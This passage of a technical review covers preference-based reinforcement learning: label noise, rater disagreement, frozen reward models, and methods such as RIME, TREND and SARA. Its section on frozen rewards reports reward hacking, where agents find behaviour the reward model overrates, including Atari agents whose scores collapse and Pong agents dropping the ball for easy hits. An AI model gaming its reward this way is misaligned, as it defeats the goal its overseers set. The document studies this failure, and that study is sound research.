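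The timing of feedback may add to the problem. Ibarz and colleagues cite *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) for the view that people are bad at shaping reward. That paper models a trainer who praises an action when it is better than what the agent usually does. The same mediocre action can then earn praise early in training and criticism later, once the agent has improved. This works if the agent uses each piece of feedback only once, but a reward model trains on old and new labels together. Comparing two clips should reduce the effect, since the rater does not need to consider how the agent usually performs. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, while Ibarz and colleagues kept all of theirs. This difference may still matter, but neither team tested it.

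### What happens when the feedback stops

Ibarz and colleagues also tested training without new labels. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The learned reward kept rising during training while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

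These frozen models were trained on error-free scripted labels, so rater error can't be the cause. A new agent can reach situations that the old labels don't cover, where the model's reward estimates are little more than guesses, and training then pushes the agent towards situations where those estimates are too high. During normal training, such behaviour soon appears in the clips, raters mark it down, and the updated model corrects the error. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops of this kind in ordinary runs, especially with noisy labels, but they saw persistent reward hacking only after labelling had stopped.

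In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) investigated the causes using simulated labels on the HalfCheetah robot. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the original agent but led to worse performance in new agents trained on its frozen reward model. This is probably because a better agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns fine distinctions among good behaviour and very little about how a new agent should improve.

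McKinney and colleagues found that averaging five reward models prevented the failure in a small artificial world, because the models rarely overvalued the same unfamiliar situation. Christiano and colleagues had averaged three models. Ibarz and colleagues used only one, which may have made their frozen models easier to exploit.

Frozen rewards sometimes work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct imperfect reward functions. New agents trained on the repaired functions came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. However, performance in the glucose task fell when a new agent trained for much longer than the one used during the repair.

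Much of the value of non-expert raters' labels comes from looking at what the agent is doing now, and it takes no special skill to see that an agent is running in circles. How quickly the labels arrive may matter more than the rater's skill. In Ibarz and colleagues' runs with human raters, new labels arrived about every six hours, by which time the agent had taken more than a million further steps.

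Continuing feedback closes a loophole only if raters dislike the behaviour they see. The contractors on Pong and Breakout labelled clips throughout training, but their agents still learned to drop the ball for an easy hit. Clips of the easy hit looked good to the contractors, so more labels of the same kind would have reinforced the behaviour.

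## Random labelling mistakes and how many labels they cost

More labels cancel out random mistakes, which are independent of one another, but would not have corrected the Pong contractors' bias towards easy hits. The number of labels needed is easy to calculate, although the mistakes often harm agents' performance more than the calculation suggests.

### The cost of a flipped label

Let $p$ be the probability that a rater who never slips prefers segment 1 to segment 2. Now suppose every label has the same probability ε of coming out reversed. The database shows a preference for segment 1 in two cases: the rater prefers it and doesn't slip, or the rater prefers segment 2 and does. The probability of seeing that label is

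$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

An even split between raters gives no sign of which segment is better, so the signal is how far the preference is from 50%. Random mistakes that flip each label with probability $\varepsilon$ multiply this distance by $1-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, a true preference of 70% appears as 66%.

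The random scatter in the labels does not shrink with it. The share of $n$ labels that favour segment 1 has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, or about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ when $q$ is near one half. The ratio of signal to scatter is therefore about

$$2\sqrt{n}\,(1-2\varepsilon)\left|p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

To keep this ratio the same as ε rises, $n$ has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

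| Mistake rate ε | Signal left | Labels needed, compared with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 0.25 | 50% | 4 times |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25 times |

At ε = 0.5, no number of labels is enough. The Atari contractors' error rate of 5% to 10% falls in the first two rows, where mistakes add few labels to the number needed.

These figures are minimums, which apply to close pairs, where labels vary a lot even without slips. If careful raters would favour one segment 90% of the time, slips make the labels more variable as well as weakening the signal. With ε = 0.1, estimating that preference equally well then takes about 2.6 times as many labels as it would without slips.

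The same factor appears in a correction that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes for language models that learn directly from comparisons. If $L$ is the loss for the recorded label and $L'$ the loss for the opposite one, the corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the flips, this equals the loss from correct labels. But dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ magnifies the random variation, so the correction removes a bias without reducing the number of labels needed. It also requires knowing ε, which the guide suggests is between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation.

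A large experiment supports the idea that random errors mostly slow learning. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The results followed the same trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely. The paper's explanation is that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

### Several raters per pair, or more pairs?

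One obvious response to slips is to show each pair to several people and take the majority answer. With ε = 0.25, three raters produce a wrong majority if exactly two of them slip or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.75 + 0.25^3 \approx 0.16$$

With five raters, the error rate falls to about 10%. After that, halving the error rate takes roughly four more raters each time, and getting below 1% takes 19 in total. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the general rule that the number of repeats needed for an error rate of η grows with $\log(1/\eta)$.

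Those repeats could have gone to new pairs instead. Multiplying the number of pairs by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, using the error rate after the vote, gives a rough idea of how many error-free labels each plan is worth:

| Use of 3,000 labels at ε = 0.25 | Pairs | Error rate | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair | 3,000 | 25% | 750 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 16% | 473 |
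| Majority of five | 600 | 10% | 377 |

Collecting three labels on each of 1,000 pairs and taking the majority vote works less well than labelling 3,000 pairs once, because voting treats a 2–1 result the same as a 3–0 result. Keeping the vote counts would fix that, but 1,000 pairs would still cover less behaviour than 3,000. In reinforcement learning, new pairs take almost no effort to obtain because the agent constantly produces new clips.

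The arithmetic assumes that the reward model averages out labelling errors, but a neural network may memorise some of the wrong labels instead. Voting also makes more sense when clips are scarce or when a team needs a small, reliable test set. With repeated labels, the team can also measure how often each rater disagrees with the others, which helps it weight raters by skill.

### What B-Pref found

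Before 2021, most experiments with scripted labellers used perfect ones. The flawed labeller in B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, handles each pair in this order:

1. If neither segment's total reward reaches a threshold, it skips the pair.
2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks a winner with the Bradley–Terry formula. A short-sighted version gives later steps more weight.
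4. It reverses the answer with probability ε.

The main experiments tested one fault at a time. For skips and ties, the threshold was 10% of the current agent's average total reward over a clip of the same length, so it rose as the agent improved.

Lee and colleagues used four simulated tasks: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot called Quadruped, and a robot arm that either presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. They compared two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE is an earlier method by three of Lee's team. It first lets the agent explore without labels, so that raters have varied clips to compare. It also stores the agent's past experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes.

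PEBBLE did better in most tests, and much better on the robot arm. Both methods performed fairly well with perfect labels, ties and skips, but often did badly when 10% of labels were flipped or when β = 1.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later reran PEBBLE for their paper *RIME*. On Walker it averaged 877 with perfect labels and 749 with 10% of labels flipped, a loss of 15%. On Quadruped it averaged 620 with perfect labels and 209 across five mistake rates of up to 30%, even though the runs at the higher rates used twice as many labels.

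Surprisingly, ties and skips beat perfect labels on Quadruped. Lee and colleagues noticed this first, and in Cheng and colleagues' rerun PEBBLE scored 743 with ties and 776 with skips. The likely reason is that a perfect labeller picks a winner even when one clip earned only a hundredth of a point more. Such close pairs are common early in training, when the robot mostly flails about. The loss treats each label as a definite preference and keeps falling as the two predicted rewards move apart, so the model learns a large difference where there is hardly any. With a tie, the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal, which is nearly correct. Skipping removes pairs in which both clips are useless.

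A flipped label does much more damage because it can occur on any pair, including one where the robot walks in one clip and lies on its back in the other.

The advantage of ties and skips isn't certain. Cheng and colleagues' averages come from five runs each, and the scores with perfect labels varied widely (a standard deviation of 194). Another method in the same comparison did slightly worse with ties and skips than with perfect labels. Still, Lee and colleagues found another sign that ties are useful. When the program chose pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, the scripted labeller labelled more pairs as ties, but the agent still did better than with randomly chosen pairs.

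### Why agents suffer more than the arithmetic suggests

By the formula, 10,000 labels with 10% flips are equivalent to 6,400 error-free ones, and 20,000 labels with 30% flips are equivalent to 3,200. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on the button-pressing task, PEBBLE succeeded 93% of the time with the first set and 22% with the second. The second set still contained plenty of information, because Cheng and colleagues' own method reached 80% with it.

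One cause is the small number of labels. The Walker experiments with 10% flips used 500 labels, so about 50 were wrong. Averaging corrects a wrong label only if other labels cover similar behaviour. With 500 labels spread over everything a two-legged robot can do, a wrong label may be the only one about a particular stumble.

The reward model also has far more adjustable weights than it needs. Its three neural networks have tens of thousands each, which is enough to fit every wrong label exactly. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that such networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions.

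The loss function gives a wrong label the most influence on pairs that the reward model has already learned correctly. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, compare how strongly a wrong and a right label for the same pair push the model. If the model gives the correct answer a probability $P$, the wrong label pushes $P/(1-P)$ times as hard as the right one, which is 9 times at 90% and 99 times at 99%.

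Then the agent trains on the result. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of an action, meaning all the reward likely to follow from it. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is off by δ on average, the value estimates can be off by as much as

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the weight on each later step compared with the one before. In their experiments γ was 0.99, so an error can grow a hundredfold. This is a worst case, in which the errors all point the same way, but training pushes in that direction because the agent seeks out behaviour that the reward model overrates, as it did with the frozen Atari reward models. PEBBLE's rescoring also means that a bad update to the reward model affects the agent's whole stored history at once.

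### Allowing for mistakes in the formula

The oldest remedy is Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random. It replaces the model's predicted probability $P$ with

$$0.9P + 0.05$$

This is the flip formula from the start of the section with ε = 0.05. It keeps the prediction between 5% and 95%, so a single wrong label can add at most about 3.0 to the loss. It also weakens the effect of a wrong label when the model is very confident in the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, a wrong label normally produces a gradient of size 0.99 with respect to the difference in reward, but the allowance reduces this to 0.15.

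Lee and colleagues tested a similar-looking fix, which they attribute to Christiano and colleagues, and it hardly helped when 10% of labels were flipped on Walker. Their version changes the labels instead of the prediction, so 1 becomes 0.95 and 0 becomes 0.05. In the example above, the wrong label would still push with a strength of 0.94. Cheng and colleagues also found almost no benefit from these soft labels at 30% flips. Neither result is evidence against the original allowance, which limits the effect of wrong labels much more strongly.

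### Filtering out suspect labels

Newer methods try to identify incorrect labels by using the order in which networks learn. If a network learns the general pattern first, labels that contradict it will have a high loss for a while, and the program can detect them before the network memorises them.

RIME, Cheng and colleagues' method, adds a filter to PEBBLE:

1. During the exploration stage, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar positions. RIME trains the reward model to predict this reward, so that the model isn't random when the first labels arrive.
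2. At each later update, the program calculates every label's cross-entropy loss.
3. It trusts labels whose loss is below a threshold. If correct labels have a loss of at most ρ, a wrong one must have a loss of at least about $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$. For ρ = 0.1 that is 2.35, so there is a wide gap between them. The program adds some tolerance because the agent's behaviour keeps changing, and reduces it over time.
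4. If the loss is above 6.9, the model gives the rater's choice less than one chance in a thousand, and the program reverses the label.
5. It leaves out the labels in between and trains the reward model on the rest.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with plain PEBBLE, with soft labels and with a simpler filter that drops up to 30% of the labels, starting with those that have the highest loss. With 30% flips, the results were:

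| Task | PEBBLE | Soft labels | Simple filter | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 431 | 425 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped (return) | 125 | 117 | 295 | 301 |
| Button Press (success) | 22% | 28% | 74% | 80% |
| Hammer (success) | 9% | 4% | 38% | 59% |

The simple filter achieves much of the gain, although the maximum share of labels it could drop happened to equal the true mistake rate, which helped it.

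RIME still needs more labels when some of them are wrong. Cheng and colleagues also varied the mistake rate and the number of labels separately, so their results can be used to check the $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule. In the next table, the number before each score is the equivalent number of error-free labels under this rule.

| Labels | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% flips | 80: 493 | 320: 117 | 1,600: 39% |
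| 30% flips, twice the labels | 160: 741 | 640: 301 | 3,200: 80% |
| 20% flips | 180: 806 | 720: 400 | 3,600: 92% |
| 10% flips | 320: 909 | 1,280: 484 | 6,400: 99.9% |
| 20% flips, twice the labels | 360: 894 | 1,440: 477 | 7,200: 93% |

The scores rise with the calculated value of the labels in all three tasks and then level off. This is a rough check, because each cell has only five runs and the results vary a lot between runs. But it suggests that once a filter stops the reward model from memorising mistakes, the rule is a decent guide to how much random flips reduce the value of the labels.

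RIME's results may also depend on details of the set-up. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) reran it in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, apparently with the same numbers of labels. With 30% of labels flipped, they got almost the original score on Quadruped (313) but only 363 on Walker, half the original. With 40% flipped, scores fell to 120 on Walker and 102 on Quadruped. HalfCheetah, a running task, still reached 309, down from 652 with 10% flipped. By the rule, 1,000 labels with 40% flipped are equivalent to only 40 error-free ones, so one would expect a near-collapse.

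Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with people. Five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. They got no guidance beyond the goal. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function that experts wrote for the task. RIME's agent still learned to do several backflips in a row, but PEBBLE did much worse with labels from the same students.

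If those disagreements had been random flips, each student's 100 labels would have been about as informative as four error-free ones, which are very unlikely to be enough to teach a backflip. The students probably disagreed with the script mostly on close pairs, or had their own reasonable ideas about what a good backflip looks like. A 40% disagreement rate between people and a script can therefore be much less harmful than 40% random flips.

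### Adding an expert's demonstration

With filters like RIME's, a reward model that picks its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training three reward models in a circle, where each model picks the 60% of labels with the lowest loss for the next one to train on. The models start from different random weights, so they are less likely to share an error. The agent also imitates one to three expert demonstrations before and during training.

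With 40% of the labels flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on three robot-arm tasks. On Button Press, PEBBLE failed completely at that rate. Filtering the labels with the circle of models raised success to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. PEBBLE with the demonstration but without the filter no longer failed completely, but it still did poorly.

On the hammering task, the filter raised the share of correct labels from 60% to about 80%. If the remaining errors were random, each label kept would be as useful as nine unfiltered labels, which would easily make up for discarding 40% of the data. But the remaining errors are the ones a reward model failed to detect, so the gain is probably smaller.

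Most of the success with 40% of labels flipped thus depends on a small amount of expert help. A demonstration contains no labelling mistakes and gives the agent a useful starting point, as in the Atari experiments.

TREND can also tolerate only a limited share of wrong labels. Huang and colleagues replaced the scripted labeller with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that can compare images. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong, and TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time. On the other two tasks, the error rate was as high as 50%, and both TREND and the method it was meant to improve on struggled.

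### Methods that don't look for the wrong labels

An algorithm can also limit the damage from wrong labels without identifying them. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with a wide range of possible reward functions and rule some out after every batch of ten labels. With perfect labels, a reward function would have to agree with all ten to be kept. If up to 20% of the labels may be wrong, it has to agree with only eight, so a single mistaken label can't rule out the correct reward function.

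With 30% flips this method scored 417 on a walking task, against 277 for a reward model trained in PEBBLE's way. With perfect labels the two were close, at 459 and 444. (The robot planned its movements from the learned reward and did not train a policy, so these scores aren't comparable with the Walker results above.)

The user has to guess the highest share of wrong labels in any batch. Guessing 30% when the truth was 20% did little harm, but assuming no mistakes lowered performance considerably. The mathematical guarantee holds only if no batch exceeds the guessed share. Xie and colleagues flipped a fixed share of the labels in each batch, but real mistakes come in clusters. At a 20% mistake rate, about a third of batches of ten would contain more than two wrong labels.

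Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, drops the pairs and puts all the preferred clips in one group and all the rejected clips in another. It learns what the preferred clips have in common, then rewards an agent for behaving like them. A clip put in the preferred group by mistake has little effect because it doesn't resemble the others.

SARA was tested on fixed archives of robot behaviour, each with 100 to 500 human comparisons, to which random label flips were added. Its average score over six tasks was about 78 with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels flipped, and 71 with 40% flipped. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model scored 77 with no added flips, 67 with 20% and 61 with 40%.

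These declines are surprisingly small for so few labels, probably because the agents learned from fixed archives. An agent trained this way stays close to the recorded behaviour, so it can walk reasonably well even with a useless reward. On one walking task with 40% flips, the standard model's rewards had a slightly negative correlation with the benchmark reward, yet the agent still scored 94, compared with 108 when it trained on the benchmark reward. An agent that collects its own experience isn't kept close to recorded behaviour, so SARA's results don't show that it would cope equally well with 40% flips.

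### Where these methods stop working

All of these methods need the correct labels to outnumber the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues flipped labels for Quadruped tasks and found that every preference-based method they tested got worse as the share of flipped labels approached 50%, and their own method's advantage shrank. Above 50%, a filter would throw out the correct labels.

Wrong labels also have to be scattered for the filters to work, because the filters compare each label with what the model has learned from the rest. Li and colleagues found that RIME often did worse when mistakes depended on what was in the clips.

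In practice, the chance of a labelling mistake depends on the pair being compared. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that people comparing language model answers agree when one answer ignores an explicit instruction, but their choices vary when one answer is more practical and the other more sympathetic. A single error rate ε is therefore too high for the first kind of pair and too low for the second.

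## Why crowd labels help less as the agent improves

The comparisons raters face change during training. At first a simulated robot mostly flails, and later most of its clips look competent. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a crowd through whole training runs to see how this change affected its labels. Compared with agents trained on scripted labels, agents trained on crowd labels did better at the start, about as well while labelling continued, and worse after it ended.

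### The crowd study

The team trained the two-legged Walker robot to stand, walk and run. Each agent took 500,000 steps, the first 10,000 without labels. Ten rounds of labelling followed, 20,000 steps apart, the last at step 190,000. In each round the program picked 200 pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, and 50 people judged each pair. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and 100 labelled pairs from each round went into training. In total, 2,033 people took part and gave an average of 138 answers each.

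Before the first round, the robot behaved the same way for every task and every kind of label, so the crowd and the script labelled identical clips in that round. Metcalf and colleagues removed 27 pairs from both sets because most people couldn't judge them. In later rounds, each agent produced its own clips, so those rounds are not a like-for-like comparison.

These are the normalised returns, averaged over ten runs:

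| Task | Labels | After the first round | Up to step 190,000 | After step 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Stand | Script | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Walk | Crowd | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Walk | Script | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Run | Crowd | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Run | Script | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues divide each agent's return by that of an ordinary agent at the same point in training. The early 1.01 for running therefore means only that the crowd-trained robot did about as well as an ordinary agent that had barely begun to learn. The crowd-trained walking and running agents kept gaining on the ordinary agent after the last labels, so the late figures don't show crowd-trained agents getting worse. The script-trained agents gained more over the same period.

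The most likely reason for the crowd's early lead is that people could call two clips equal, and often did. The script allowed a tie only when the two totals were exactly the same, so it picked a winner in every pair, even when both robots were flailing. As in Lee and colleagues' tests on Quadruped, forced choices between useless clips probably trained the reward model on differences that hardly existed. A script that also tied nearly equal clips might have done as well as the crowd, but the study didn't include one.

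### Did the comparisons get harder?

According to Metcalf and colleagues, the late gap appears because people can't guide an agent as well as the script can once the agent's behaviour is close to the target. The differences become too fine for people to rank, and the resulting reward model does badly on skilled behaviour it hasn't seen.

Their own data on agreement make this hard to believe. Fleiss' κ was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. To get a feel for these numbers, suppose raters had only two answers, used both equally often and found all pairs equally hard. Then

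$$\kappa = (2p-1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who give the more popular answer. On these assumptions $p$ rose from 66% to 84%. If people had been struggling to tell the clips apart, their answers should have become more scattered. Metcalf and colleagues even suggest in their analysis that the task became easier, although their list of main findings says that it became challenging.

An average can hide a mixture of easy and hard pairs. In the last round for walking and running, ties were about as common as preferences, so many of those pairs may really have been close. But for standing, ties kept falling, and most pairs had high agreement by the eighth round. The crowd-trained agent fell furthest behind on standing, so the paper's explanation is weakest for the task with the largest gap.

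Perhaps the raters shared a goal that differed from the one behind the scripted labels. Crowd labels matched scripted ones least often in the standing task, even though raters agreed strongly with one another. In the walking task, the crowd-trained robot learned what was technically a run, with both feet off the ground at once. Raters were told, in instructions taken from Christiano and colleagues, to look first at how far the robot moved to the right, whereas the benchmark gives full marks for any forward speed above one metre per second. A rater who kept preferring the faster robot would therefore start to disagree with the script once the robot walked well. The match between crowd and script did drop in the last two walking rounds, though it rose slightly for standing and running. This explanation is only a guess, because Metcalf and colleagues didn't ask raters why they chose as they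 did.

Grading agents on the benchmark also favours the script. This matters most late in training, when the benchmark may be the only measure that detects the remaining differences. Metcalf and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the finished robots, so a score of 0.61 for standing could mean that the robot stands badly or that it stands in a way people like but that scores poorly on the benchmark.

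The timing of the gap suggests another cause. Up to step 190,000, the crowd-trained and script-trained agents were within 0.02 of each other on every task. The gap opened after labelling stopped, while the agents trained for another 310,000 steps on frozen reward models. Frozen models often fail on unfamiliar behaviour, as in the Atari experiments. The script-trained agents had frozen models too, so the freeze can't be the whole cause. But scripted labels all follow one formula, and a network may generalise from them to new behaviour more easily than from the majority opinions of a changing crowd. If so, the crowd's late labels might have been good, and the mistake was to stop collecting labels.

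It would help to separate these possibilities if the crowd kept labelling until the end of training, or if the script relabelled the crowd-trained agent's late clips and training was then run on both sets of labels. Metcalf and colleagues made that second comparison only for the first round. For now, a different standard and poor generalisation both fit the results better than the idea that people could no longer see which robot was better.

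Other studies don't show that people are generally poor at judging skilled behaviour either. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, human labels lowered the score from 108 to 91 on an archive of expert and mediocre walking. On a similar archive for a hopping robot, human labels led to a slightly higher score than scripted ones, 109 against 106.

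### Keeping only the pairs that raters agree on

If disagreement among raters is a sign of bad labels, keeping only the pairs with high agreement should help. Metcalf and colleagues tried this with the first-round labels. They trained agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
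| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreed on | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreed on | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement were the worst choice on every task, so agreement is somewhat informative. But random pairs clearly beat high-agreement pairs on walking, and beat them by a smaller margin on standing. High agreement probably selects pairs with an obvious difference, such as one robot upright and another on its back. A reward model trained mostly on those pairs learns little about the cases in between.

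The test was limited because only 173 pairs were left after the unusable ones were removed, so 27 pairs were in both the top and bottom groups. It also used labels from the start of training, when agreement was low, so it can't show whether filtering would have reduced the gap at the end of training.

### Why close pairs need so many votes

People judge less accurately when the two options are closely matched, whether or not that explains the Walker results. The clearest test is in *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), where five people watched a reference video of a four-legged robot, then said which of two other robots moved more like it. Everyone had the same goal, and each of the 105 questions had a known answer. When the two robots were almost equally close to the reference, people answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When the difference was large enough, they always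 chose correctly.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this kind of decline. The table uses β = 1. The third column gives the number of votes needed for the expected majority to reach significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The last column gives the chance that a majority of 50 raters picks the better clip.

| Reward gap | Chance that one rater picks the better clip | Votes needed to settle the direction | Chance that a majority of 50 is right |
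|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 5 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | About 45 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 52% | About 1,100 | 64% |

For the smaller gaps, the number of votes comes from

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.25}{(P - 0.5)^2}$$

where $P$ is the chance that one rater picks the better clip. When the gap is small, $P - 0.5$ is about a quarter of it, so halving the gap takes four times as many votes. Even then the test comes out significant only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, one would need about 100 votes for a gap of 0.5 and about 2,500 for a gap of 0.1.

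A constant mistake rate weakens the signal by the same proportion on every pair of clips. Mistakes caused by similarity occur only when the two clips are nearly equal in quality, as they will be if the agent's behaviour becomes consistently good. Early on, one clip might show a fall and the other a few steps, while later both might show the same gait with a slightly different stride.

How soon this becomes a problem depends on β. Standing earns the Walker at most one point per step, or 50 points in a 50-step clip. If β were 1 on that scale, a rater would pick the better of two clips 95% of the time when their scores differed by 3 points, so close scores would cause many errors only once the robot stood almost perfectly. Close scores could explain a robot stuck at about 60% of the normal score only if β were far below 1.

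### Why the program picks close pairs

Many programs, including the one in the crowd study, make the problem worse by sending labelers the pairs on which copies of the reward model disagree most.

Suppose two copies misjudge the difference in reward by one unit, in opposite directions. If the clips are equally good, one copy gives the left clip a 27% chance of winning and the other gives it 73%. If the left clip is three units better, they give it 88% and 98%. The copies are equally wrong about the reward in both cases, but their predictions differ by 46 percentage points on the close pair and only 10 on the clear one, so the rule selects the close pair for the rater.

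Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, prove that reward models disagree more about a pair of clips as the true gap between the clips shrinks. The proof assumes that each model makes independent errors of the same typical size on both clips, and it uses an approximation for the logistic curve. The team also had people label pairs with different gaps, and the labels matched the benchmark less often as the gap narrowed.

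The assumption of independent errors doesn't hold for clips that look nearly the same. A network gives such clips nearly the same reward, so its errors cancel and all the copies predict a draw. Choosing pairs by disagreement is therefore more likely to turn up clips that look different but earn similar rewards, such as a fast robot leaning forward and a slower one that stays upright. Raters may find that choice easy, but their answer depends on whether they care more about speed or posture, so a crowd with its own standard would also depart from the benchmark on these pairs.

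*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each way of choosing pairs led to a usable answer. The answers came from a script that skipped any pair whose rewards differed by less than a set threshold. On four tasks, the script could judge only 13% to 32% of the pairs picked by a disagreement-based method, compared with 36% to 50% for a plain reward model that didn't use disagreement to pick pairs.

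Yet the agent trained with the disagreement rule scored higher than the agent trained without it on all nine tasks in the main comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. It swept an object into a hole 61% of the time, compared with 23% for the other agent. So a few answers to hard questions can improve an agent more than many answers to easy ones.

Choosing questions by disagreement doesn't always help, even with perfect answers. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, the main method did much worse with disagreement-based questions than with random ones on two of twelve tasks. The scripted labels had no errors, so the gap can't be due to raters finding those questions harder.

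### What a wrong answer on a close pair costs

A wrong answer about two nearly identical clips should do little harm, because the reward model only learns that a slightly worse clip is slightly better. Li and colleagues tested this with simulated errors and found that the harm depends on how "nearly identical" is defined.

With 40% of its labels wrong, the Walker still scored 360 when the errors fell mainly on clips with similar recorded movements, but only 120 when they were random. The difference was even larger in a pole-balancing task where a small vision-language model supplied the labels. Nearly 46% of its labels were wrong, but most of the errors were on similar images, and the agent scored −201. With random errors at the same rate, the agent failed completely and scored −2,237.

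Errors did more damage when they fell on pairs that the reward model rated almost equally. With 30% of labels wrong, a running robot scored 182, compared with 473 under random errors, and with 40% wrong it learned almost nothing. The reward model can be wrong, so some of these pairs may have been very different in reality. Filters such as RIME also have trouble catching these errors. If the model rates a pair as even, a wrong label has the same loss as a right one, 0.69, which is low enough for the label to appear reliable.

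This simulation is harsher than real life because it reversed every label below the threshold, whereas a person who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right about half the time. The pattern also varied by robot. On the Walker, errors of this kind did less harm than random ones at most error rates.

### Easier questions

One remedy is to consider how confidently a person could answer a question before asking it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that must learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, a program designed to rule out half the possibilities will ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The correct answer would be very useful, but nobody can see the difference. The paper proves that a popular rule of this kind, called volume removal, can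 give its highest score to a question with two identical options.

Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest information gain:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and ω stands for a possible set of preferences. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the person's answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the possible preferences. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person knows.

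Suppose the robot assigns each clip an equal probability of being the better one and assumes the gap between them is 3. At β = 1, one answer then supplies about 0.72 bits. With a gap of 0.5 it supplies 0.044 bits, and with a gap of 0.1 only 0.0018, about 1/400 of the information supplied at a gap of 3.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in simulation and 12 on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behaviour. The rewards in these experiments were weighted sums of a few known features, which makes the calculation much simpler than for a neural network. The rule also depends on how accurately it models the person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) refines that model by giving every feature its own β in each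 question, so the robot can account for which features a person is likely to pay attention to.

### Letting raters say that two clips are equal

A tie option lets people report that a pair is too close to call instead of guessing. In Kadokawa and colleagues' test, those who did choose a side were right more than 80% of the time even on the closest pairs. The Bradley–Terry model predicts only 52% for a forced choice with a gap of 0.1, which suggests that people have a fair idea of when they are unsure.

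When raters can't mark a tie, their guesses end up in the data as if they were real preferences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a language model's reward model then learns the wrong strength of preference. If 40% of raters prefer one answer and the rest see no difference, a forced choice makes it look as though 70% prefer it and 30% prefer the other.

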